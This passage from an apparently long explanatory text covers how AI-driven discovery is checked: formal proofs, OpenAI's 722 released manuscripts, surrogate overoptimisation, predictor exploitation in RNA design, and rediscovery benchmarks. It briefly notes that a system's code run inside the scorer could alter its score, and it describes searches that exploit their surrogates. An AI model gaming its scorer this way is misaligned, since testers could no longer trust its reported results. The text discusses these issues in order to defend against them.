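Precise arithmetic doesn't help if the scorer omits a requirement. This is how the program described earlier got a high score while scheduling only 3 of 300 database transactions. A sensible defence is to have a second person write another scorer from the original problem, without seeing the first scorer's code, and to keep the search from accessing it. The system should also output the finished object as plain data, because if the scorer runs the system's own code in the same process, that code may be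 able to alter the score.

### Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

Exact checks make it possible to build a benchmark without an answer key. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems and the benchmark HorizonMath both collect mostly unsolved problems for which a program can verify a proposed answer. An answer that passes the check on an unsolved problem may be a discovery, in addition to raising the system's score.

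FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 problems described earlier, uses Lean proofs instead. The systems have no internet access, so they cannot look up a recently posted solution. Epoch AI gives them an offline collection of mathematics papers, along with tools such as a computer algebra system.

Published solutions will end up in the training data of later models. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. For later models, Epoch AI plans to remove the problems solved before each model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves fewer problems, which will tend to be the hardest.

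The benchmark is too small to measure low success rates accurately. If its 68 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, GPT-6 Astra's two successes would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, far more results than any benchmark had produced. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the results came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results followed one fixed procedure.

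Some of the claims are very large. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central question in theoretical computer science, and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part exactly 1/2. The manuscript claims only that none has a real part above 7/8, which would be a major advance but would leave the hypothesis open.

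Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By their count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which nobody can verify with a quick calculation like the one that refuted Euler's conjecture. About 42% of the main results have a complete proof in Lean.

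The model's success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a result | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI claims a full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| The main result has a Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

At most 156 results can meet the strictest standard, which is to be both a full solution and formally proved. The model may also have solved problems that aren't in the table, since International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The 3.9% is the closest match to the 3% that GPT-6 Astra achieved on FrontierMath Erdős, where only Lean proofs count, but the two sets of problems differ, and OpenAI chose the problems in its own set.

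The 4,000 also affects the estimated cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about 11 times that, or between $1,100 and $11,000.

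Lean proofs exist for 156 of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Any of those statements could in principle be missing a condition like "p > n".

### Withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. In *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections in science, traced all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions.

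Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. This matters to a tester because an internal audit that catches errors provides some evidence about the manuscripts it has passed, while errors found by outsiders are evidence that the audit missed them.

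The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) covers only errors that somebody had found and OpenAI had judged beyond repair, so it isn't the error rate. The three failures also weren't independent, and a tester who treated them as separate would misjudge how the errors arise. One faulty lemma can undermine every result that depends on it, which is a good reason to publish a map of which manuscripts depend on which.

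To estimate the error rate, experts could pick main results at random from the 216 or so without a Lean proof and referee each one properly. If they refereed 59 and found no fatal errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole group had one, assuming they didn't miss any in the sample. Refereeing 59 results is a lot of work, but much less than refereeing them all.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

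A week before the release, an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), had published standards for it. AGMAI is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. AGMAI states that its members accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

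AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. Its first request is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. For companies that do so anyway, it recommends that papers a mathematician fully understands go through the usual journals and talks. Most of its technical recommendations concern papers that nobody yet understands, and OpenAI followed these recommendations only in part.

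| Recommendation | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept |
| Name the model | An unnamed internal model |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results at most |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Give the time and cost for each result | An average for the whole release |
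| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 42% of main results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted |

The sources for the entry on prompts disagree. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI did not release them. Engadget also says that the advisory group confirmed the results. This appears to be a mistake, since Mediafax reports that the group said its involvement does not validate the results.

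Outsiders cannot use the model or see which problems it failed to solve, which limits what the release can show about the system. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Other mathematicians could then judge whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones, and later systems could attempt the same problems.

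### Two views of the release

OpenAI's defence is that it described the manuscripts accurately. It called them raw research data, warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems, and promised to record corrections as new versions. It has also said it will fund workshops and conferences on the major results. Waiting until every proof had a Lean version would have kept correct results from mathematicians who could use them, and AGMAI itself wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

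Critics object that OpenAI left the work of checking to everyone else. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks it should have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Some of the writing is also very poor. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If experts can't follow a proof and it has no Lean version, there is no working way to check it.

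Townsend's proposal seems better for a company that wants to show what its system can do. OpenAI could have announced the 156 or so formalised results as its evidence and posted the rest separately as unverified candidates. This would not have delayed the release of any results, and it would have prevented headlines about hundreds of solved problems that were based mostly on proofs nobody outside the company had checked.

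Checking has been slow since then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and prominent user of Lean, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, so coverage in some areas may be well below the 42% average. A later Infobae article, from 29 November 2026, still puts the formalised share at about 42%, although it may be repeating October's count. In that article, Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

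A meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in late October recommended a longer-term remedy. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that subject experts should guide the construction of shared formal libraries. These would help especially with mismatched statements. If hundreds of projects use the same definition of a smooth surface, many people have a reason to read it closely, but a definition that an AI system writes for a single proof may never have a human reader.

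## Checking candidates with simulators and predictive models

A laboratory assay can show that a molecule stops a bacterium from growing, but a proof assistant cannot. Before the assay is run, a tester often has to rely on a surrogate, which is a simulator or predictive model that stands in for a real-world test. Surrogates are fast enough for a discovery system to score millions of candidates and send only the best to the laboratory. But surrogates can accept bad candidates and reject good ones, so they are neither sound nor complete oracles.

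The kind of surrogate depends on the field. In drug design, a docking program fits a model of a molecule into a model of the protein the drug should block, and scores the fit. Materials scientists use density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, to calculate whether a proposed crystal would be stable. Protein designers use programs such as AlphaFold to predict how a designed protein and its target would fit together. These programs also give a confidence score, and designers treat high confidence as a sign that the two will bind. Each of these scores covers only part of the claim. For example, a molecule may fit a bacterial protein perfectly but never get inside the bacterium.

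Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, write that researchers first used surrogates to suggest what to test, but some now report surrogate scores as outcomes or add predictions to the training data as though they were measurements. They construct a case with two candidates in which a search that counts its own predictions as measurements always certifies the wrong one, without running any experiments. Their rule is that predictions may guide what a search tries next, but its conclusions must rest on real evaluations.

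### Why the best score is too high

Even if a surrogate's errors average out to zero over all candidates, it will tend to overrate the candidate that it ranks highest. Suppose that a candidate has true value v and the surrogate makes an error e, so the score is s = v + e. Suppose also that v and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σv² and σe². For such variables, the average true value at a given score is the score multiplied by Cov(v, s)/Var(s). The two parts of this fraction are

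Cov(v, s) = Cov(v, v) + Cov(v, e) = σv²

Var(s) = σv² + σe²

and therefore

E[v | s] = s · σv²/(σv² + σe²).

If both variances are 1, a candidate's true value is, on average, half its score. The other half is error, because candidates with lucky errors are more likely to score high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more general version of this formula in a study of reward models, which are surrogates for human judgments of a language model's answers.

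The next step is to estimate the best score. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 10,000 candidates, this is about 3.83. The scores have a variance of 2, so the best score is about 3.83 × √2 = 5.4, and the candidate that gets it is worth about 2.7 on average.

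| Candidates scored | Variance of the error | Best score | Average true value of that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

A larger search finds better candidates, but it also overstates their value by more. Ma and Zhao call this overstatement a "selection tax" and prove that for a broad class of errors it can't exceed 2σe√(ln N) on average, where N is the number of candidates. In the last row of the table, the surrogate with the larger errors produces a much higher best score but a worse candidate, so judging a system by its top score can be misleading.

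### When a higher score means a worse candidate

With independent normal errors, choosing the highest score still makes sense because the expected true value always rises with the score. This can fail if a few errors are very large. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a simulator fault that adds 10 to its score. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten would have faulty scores of around 10, while the best of the others would score about 5.4. The top ten would consist almost entirely of candidates with faulty scores, and their true values would average close to zero, no better than choosing at random.

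This fault would barely change standard measures of accuracy. It raises the variance of the error only from 1 to about 1.1, and a random sample of 200 candidates would contain no faulty ones 82% of the time. Measuring the top ten candidates would reveal the fault immediately.

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers errors in a score that are independent of the true value but far more prone to extremes. It proves that as the required score rises without limit, the average true value of qualifying candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law, in which extreme values are relatively common, the score can become negatively correlated with the true value.

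Active optimisation makes large errors easier to find. A system that screens a fixed library can only run into the faults that the library triggers, but one that repeatedly edits a molecule and keeps any change that raises the score can move towards a fault step by step. *Diversity By Design* (2025) notes that a surrogate may overrate designs unlike those in its data, and that optimisers often exploit this. The designs that a search is looking for are often unlike those in the data. In the invented antibacterial search, for example, only 10 of the 2,000 tested molecules are active, so a model trained on them has very few examples of success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the true reward didn't always rise with the surrogate's score, which independent normal errors cannot explain.

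A surrogate that is accurate on average can still lead a search to bad candidates. Accuracy is often measured by R², the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. They recommend testing the surrogate in the way the search will use it, by repeatedly drawing a pool of candidates and measuring the one the surrogate ranks highest.

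Ma and Zhao compared their test with R² on 432 fitted surrogates, using tasks in which every true value was known. When they had plenty of measurements, their test's results had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with search performance, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33. The tasks involved choosing neural-network designs and settings, so the figures may not carry over to chemistry.

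### An RNA design procedure that exploited its predictor

The audit by Chen and colleagues shows what exploitation of a surrogate can look like. An RNA molecule is a chain of bases, some of which pair up as the chain folds. If base 1 pairs with base 10 and base 5 pairs with base 15, for example, the two pairs cross. A fold with crossing pairs is called a pseudoknot, and the task was to find sequences that fold into 60 given pseudoknots. Chen and colleagues judged the results with three programs that predict folds (pKiss, ProbKnot and ShapeKnots) and did no laboratory tests.

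Their design procedure first solves the part of the target that has no crossing pairs and adds matching bases for the rest. It then changes the sequence repeatedly, using pKiss to check the fold. The 43 successes mentioned earlier, out of 60 targets, relied on pKiss alone. Only 2 of those 43 designs passed ProbKnot, which the procedure had never used, and one passed the full panel.

The fall from 43 to 1 is weak evidence that the other 42 designs are wrong. Chen and colleagues also ran the predictors on 80 natural RNAs with known pseudoknots, and all three recovered the crossing pairs in only one of them. If designed sequences passed at the same rate, probably no more than one or two of the 43 would pass even if every design were correct.

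A comparison with DesiRNA, a conventional solver, is more informative. DesiRNA looks for sequences with low free energy instead of optimising against pKiss. According to pKiss, both methods solved the same 43 targets, but 26 of DesiRNA's designs also passed ProbKnot, compared with 2 from the new procedure. Because the targets were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. On 25 targets only DesiRNA's design passed, and on one target only the new procedure's did. If the two methods were equally likely to pass, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a million times.

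Chen and colleagues interpret this as an association, because the two methods differ in more than what they optimise. ProbKnot and DesiRNA also use the same thermodynamic parameters, which may make ProbKnot more likely to accept DesiRNA's designs. ShapeKnots did not favour DesiRNA, accepting one of its 43 designs and three from the new procedure. The gap between the methods therefore depends heavily on which predictor the tester holds out.

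### The audit's six findings

Chen and colleagues then built a second procedure, which searched for designs that both pKiss and ProbKnot would accept, without using ShapeKnots. They reported six findings about this procedure rather than a single pass or fail. The table counts the targets for which all three predictors accepted the design.

| Question | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Could the predictor behind the earlier design method have accepted a pseudoknot? | No, because it cannot represent crossing pairs | Exact |
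| Does the new procedure beat the earlier method? | 1 to 9 of 60 over 24 runs, against 0 | Established |
| Does it beat the procedure that optimised pKiss alone? | 4 of 60 on average, against 0 | Established, narrowly |
| Does it beat undirected search with the same allowance? | 4 of 60 on average for both | Not established |
| Does ShapeKnots accept more of its designs than of the pKiss procedure's? | More in all three comparisons, but significantly in only one | Weak |
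| Does it work without a packaged design program? | It never called one | Established |

A single verdict would have hidden that undirected search, which changed sequences without guidance from the predictors, did just as well as the procedure by the panel's standard. The two findings that sound most definite also give little information about the procedure's skill. The exact one follows from the earlier predictor's output format, and the last one follows from how Chen and colleagues built the procedure.

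They also checked how easy the targets were by generating 60 random sequences per target, requiring only that bases meant to pair could do so. For half of the targets, at least one of these sequences folded correctly according to pKiss. Those targets accounted for 84% of the second procedure's advantage over the first. Without this check, a tester could easily credit the procedure with successes that need almost no search.

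If nothing passes an audit, the audit might be strict or it might be unable to detect success. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a positive control, a case that does pass. They used design programs written by language models. These programs also searched for agreement between pKiss and ProbKnot. In 951 paired cases where both the programs and Chen and colleagues' own procedure had satisfied those two predictors, ShapeKnots accepted 29.3% of the programs' designs and 9.5% of the procedure's, so it can distinguish between methods. The programs also called pKiss far less often, about 13 or 28 times per target, compared with 128 for the procedure.

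The control is limited to the two programs, out of six, that ran without timing out. Chen and colleagues also couldn't find out why these two programs did better. They tested seven possible explanations by building each into their own procedure, one at a time, but none made it perform as well. Two of the seven had looked convincing in the statistics beforehand.

The audit's most serious weakness is that all three predictors use the same estimated energies of neighbouring base pairs. If those energies are wrong for some sequences, all three may make errors on the same sequences. On the natural RNAs, the verdicts of pKiss and ShapeKnots had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues accept that "held out" only means that the search didn't use the predictor. In the first experiment they would run, they would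 add a predictor of a different kind.

### Using a held-out predictor

The team should keep at least one predictor entirely out of the search, never using it to filter candidates, tune settings, decide when to stop or choose between runs. After the team has sealed its list of candidates, the tester runs the held-out predictor once and reports how many candidates pass. If the team then revises the search in response, that predictor is no longer held out, and the next round needs a new one. As Chen and colleagues point out, sealing doesn't stop a system from exploiting the predictors it can use, but it lets the tester measure how much the system has exploited them.

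The held-out predictor should work on different principles from the one guiding the search, because agreement between them is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions. If a neural network guides the search, a physical calculation may be a better check than a second network trained on the same data. For designed proteins, a check can use features of the sequence as well as the predicted structure. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* used models trained on natural proteins to analyse two public collections of 11,984 and 603 designs. It found sequence features associated with successful production and binding that structural scores had not captured.

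A tester also has to check the held-out predictor on cases with known answers. In the invented antibacterial search, suppose it recognises 7 of the 10 known active molecules. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so a rejection would be weak evidence that a molecule is inactive. The cut-offs applied to a predictor's scores need checking too. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) fitted thresholds for a common binding score using 5,227 designs with laboratory results. The median threshold ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 depending on the predictor, so a cut-off chosen for one predictor may be wrong for another.

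When predictors disagree, the tester should abstain by recording the candidate as unresolved. This avoids some false claims but loses real discoveries. If three predictors each detect 70% of active molecules and their misses are independent, counting a molecule as active only when all three agree keeps just 0.7³, or about 34%, of the active ones. *ProtDBench* (2026) found the same pattern in protein design, where recall fell rapidly as more predictors had to agree. It used designs that laboratories had tested without first filtering them through AlphaFold, so the data included binders that the filter would have rejected.

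Some disagreements come from how someone ran the software. *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers* (2026) scored confidence in the predicted structures of the same 50 protein designs in two ways, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 30.1 when the predictor worked from the sequence alone and 86.3 when it started from the intended structure. The paper rejects the lower figure as an artefact. But a predictor that starts from the intended structure can reproduce it more easily, so the higher figure needs independent support. The paper provides some by measuring features such as hydrogen bonds without relying on AlphaFold's scores.

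The last precaution is to limit the search to regions where someone has validated the surrogate. In the invented search, the laboratory could exclude molecules that are too unlike the 2,000 it has tested. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) lists less strict methods, such as penalising confident predictions far from the data, averaging several surrogates, or steering away from regions of high uncertainty. All of these may exclude the most original candidates, so the laboratory could reasonably keep a separate list of promising molecules outside the validated region and label their scores as unreliable. Ma and Zhao add that the validation no longer applies once someone retrains the surrogate or the candidates drift away from those in the test.

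### Protein scores compared with laboratory results

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared surrogate scores with laboratory results. In this Anthropic study, the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed small proteins to bind to given targets and used three structure predictors to filter and rank them. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one or how it had ranked. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

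The scores were useful for choosing among designs for the same target. In the three main sets of campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all the designs on the lists. Shanehsazzadeh also rescored the designs afterwards and calculated the average precision, which is high when binders rank near the top. The three predictors reached 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order.

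Seven predictors that had not contributed to the ranking score did slightly better, at 0.57, though filtering may explain the difference. The models had already discarded designs that scored poorly on the original three predictors, so the remaining designs had similar scores on those three and were harder to tell apart. A held-out predictor avoids most of this problem, which is another reason to keep one. Because of the filtering, the study also can't show how many binders the models discarded.

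The scores were much less useful for predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it. For the next two hardest targets, only 3 of 90 and 1 of 30 designs bound. The median scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, was only slightly higher at 0.72, but 54 of 90 designs bound.

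## Hiding known discoveries and asking the system to find them again

In a rediscovery test, the tester hides a known discovery from an AI system and asks the system to find it. This evaluates the system that produces the candidates, whereas proof assistants and surrogates evaluate one candidate at a time. Because the tester knows the answer, the test can show what the system misses as well as what it gets right, and nobody has to wait for a new experiment. Many of these tests use a time split, in which the system may use only knowledge from before a certain date and has to find something discovered later.

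### The five steps

The paper *Lost in the Middle* makes a convenient example. Its finding is that language models answer questions about a long text most accurately when the relevant passage is near the beginning or the end. To test whether an AI system could have discovered this, a tester would go through five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date before anything about the finding became public. The paper's formal publication was in 2024, but its text was online in July 2023, so the cut-off has to be earlier than that.
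2. Remove later knowledge from the system. Its language model must have finished training before the cut-off, and the tester must also block web searches and any database that contains later work.
3. Write down what counts as the same finding. "Position matters" is too vague, so the answer key might require three claims: accuracy is high at the beginning, high at the end and low in the middle.
4. Give the system the question and the data, without the original method or conclusion, and run it several times.
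5. Score each run against the answer key and compare it with a baseline, such as the same language model answering from memory.

Suppose the system reports four claims, and two of them match two of the three in the key. Its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. Benchmarks often combine these into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is 57% here.

The second step is hard to do with a current model. Few people want to test a model whose training ended in early 2023, so testers usually choose recent discoveries and have little time between the model's cut-off and the test.

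### Random, date and family splits

A tester with a large collection of known results can hide part of it and let the system learn from the rest. In chemistry, which part the tester hides can decide the outcome of the test, because chemists tend to make many small variations on any molecule that works.

An invented archive contains 10,000 molecules in 1,000 families of ten, and the members of each family share a chemical core. Every molecule in 60 of the families kills a certain bacterium, and no other molecule does. A simple program predicts that a molecule will behave like the known members of its family, or that it will be inactive if it has no known relatives. The tester hides a fifth of the archive in one of three ways.

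| What the tester hides | Active molecules hidden | Active molecules found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules chosen at random | About 120 | About 120 | 100% |
| The newest molecules | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Whole families | 120 | 0 | 0% |

With the random split, the program fails on an active molecule only if all nine of its relatives are also hidden, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. For the date split, we assume that 90 of the newest active molecules belong to families chemists already knew and 30 belong to new ones. With the family split, the program has no known relatives to copy. The program contains equally little knowledge of chemistry in all three cases, but only the family split reveals this.

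A random split is still right if the system will only be used on molecules from the same population. This holds for the invented antibacterial search, where the tested molecules are a random sample of the collection, though with only 10 active ones the estimate would be very rough. The same split would greatly overstate the performance of a system meant to find new classes of antibiotic. A date split is closer to how laboratories use these systems, and the tester can report results for molecules from new families separately.

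### Recovering the findings of recent papers

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns 30 recent papers on the behaviour of language models, including *Lost in the Middle*, into rediscovery tasks. The AI agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, and has to design and run the experiments itself. A language model then splits the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the paper's claims.

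The best of four agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 score of 46.7%. Most of the runs took place in August 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Scores also varied between runs, so a single run is not enough. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

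Knowing how people made the discovery helps a tester find where a system went wrong. In one of the papers, researchers tested whether language models change their medical predictions according to a patient's race. They removed every racial clue from the clinical notes, added back a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents added labels without first removing the other clues. Two of them, including Claude Code, scored zero in every run.

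*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. The system, Station, is a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. The questions came from three papers presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and 2026. Du and Chung withheld the papers, disabled internet access and divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items before the first run. Station got credit for an item only if its final report stated the finding and gave evidence for it.

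They compared Station with Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent delegates work to others, and with AI Scientist-v2, an open-source research system that they ran with three language models.

| Withheld paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing program plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Whether a language model's outputs share a simple structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
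| How small recurrent networks store and forget inputs | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The baselines had at least as much experiment time as Station's average, but Station wrote more text than Codex. On the planning question, Station produced 7.5 to 9.0 million tokens, while Codex produced 3.3 to 4.3 million. The extra text doesn't explain the gap in results, because Station had already recovered 72.4% of the planning items a third of the way through its runs, when it had used about as many tokens as Codex.

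The averages give shallow and deep findings the same weight. On the second paper, Station recovered every item showing that the structure exists, but only 18.5% of the items about what the structure makes possible. Credit for some items also depends on the method used. Two of the 11 planning items require the experiment that the original researchers used to change the program's plans, so a system that showed the same effect another way would lose credit.

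Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, on which Station did best. He and Du fixed the items in advance and published the reports, which limits the room for favourable scoring. But someone who knows the answer can still give unintended hints through the choice of question and materials. The test would be more convincing if an outside group set the tasks.

### Comparing results with later work

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without choosing a reference paper, and compared its findings with papers that appeared after its models' training cut-offs. The first question was about subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also comes to prefer cats. Station found that the effect was strongest when the second model was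 trained with a moderate number of adjustable parameters. A separate group reported the same pattern in a later paper.

That agreement didn't show that the pattern was general. Du and Chung acknowledge follow-up work in which the pattern disappeared once researchers tuned the learning rate for each setting and used enough data. Two groups can make the same discovery because it is true or because they made the same choices. The task description had also suggested studying sensitivity to training settings, which made this match more likely.

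The second question was about models that misdescribe images. Station found that halving the output of certain components in a model's last two layers raised its score from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 other examples, the gain shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.8, although one of three other models gained 12.7. A later paper reported a similar method. Station ran only once on each question, and people searched the output for promising findings, so the two matches can't be used to estimate a success rate.

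### Marking the evidence instead of the match

A system may reach the published conclusion by luck, or reach a different one that is equally sound. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives most of its marks for the evidence behind a claim. Its 40 tasks are built from studies published between 2018 and 2024 in ten fields, including astronomy and neuroscience. The agent gets the data and a neutral goal, and decides what to claim. An AI judge then scores each claim out of 100 on 29 items.

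If S₁ and S₂ are the marks for the two best distinct claims, the score for the task is

0.60 S₁ + 0.20 S₂ + bonuses − penalty.

An agent can earn up to 10 bonus points for additional well-supported claims and up to 10 more for agreeing with two hidden findings from the original study. It can lose up to 10 points for claims that its own results contradict. An agent that matches both hidden findings without good evidence therefore scores poorly.

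Four coding agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored between 58.4 and 60.3, with no reliable difference between them. Their marks for individual qualities varied much more:

| Quality of the claim | Share of available marks |
|---|---|
| New compared with earlier literature | 83–87% |
| Traceable from data to conclusion | 78–81% |
| Specifies what would refute it | 29–33% |
| Tested against controls and rival explanations | 11–16% |
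| Survives changes in data or method | 9–14% |
| Holds on independent data | Below 1% |

In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the method used to fill gaps between measurements. An agent can check by trying a different method. The low marks for controls suggest that agents seldom make such checks, though the study used one run per task, a modest model with its reasoning mode switched off, and a single AI judge. The near-zero marks for independent data are partly due to the benchmark, since some tasks supply no second dataset.

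The high marks for novelty are also hard to interpret, because the judge compares each claim only with literature from before the original study. If the model remembered that study's conclusion from training and repeated it, the judge would count it as new.

### How the answer can leak

Contamination occurs when the system's training data or tools contain the withheld answer or strong hints of it. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* treats training data and tools as separate channels and argues that a training cut-off alone controls neither. Details of a paper can spread through Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks, and a system with web access can look up what its model never learned. Du and Chung disabled internet access. Wang and colleagues told their agents to run their own experiments and found no sign in the logs that any had looked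 up the papers, which is weaker protection than disabling access.

Yang and colleagues claim only "protocol-level blindness" for their benchmark. They can show that the answers never entered the agent's workspace, but not that the studies were absent from the model's training data.

One test for contamination is to compare a model's scores on discoveries from before and after its training cut-off. The averages that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply an F1 score of about 44% on the 18 earlier tasks and 30% on the 12 later ones. Much of this gap reflects difficulty rather than memorisation, because six of the earlier tasks were easy, compared with only one of the later tasks. If both groups had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, the averages would be about 41% and 35%. Among the hard tasks, GPT-5 did better on the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong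 sign of contamination, but they emphasise that the groups are small. The comparison would also miss contamination if the later papers had been online as drafts before the cut-off.

Du and Chung accept that Station's models may also have seen the findings already. Their training cut-offs range from January 2025 to January 2026, and ICLR makes submissions public months before the conference. The best counter-evidence Du and Chung offer is that AI Scientist-v2 and direct prompting both recovered far less with the same models. This makes simple recall an unlikely explanation for Station's lead, but a half-remembered result could still have helped an agent recognise a promising direction, which it then confirmed with real experiments.

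A tester can also disguise the discovery by changing the names used to describe it, though this may not hide a famous result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing theory. The test used three cases from the history of science and two constructed ones. The model was right in 87% of trials with the usual names and 48% with the names changed (guessing would give 50%). But it still identified relativity every time, because the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the variables are called.

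### Google's AI co-scientist and gene transfer

An unpublished discovery offers better protection because there is no paper about it for the model to have read. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) used one to test Google's AI co-scientist in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, because validating a new hypothesis could take decades.

José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After about ten years of work, the group had established that cf-PICIs can take tails from different kinds of phage and so enter different species.

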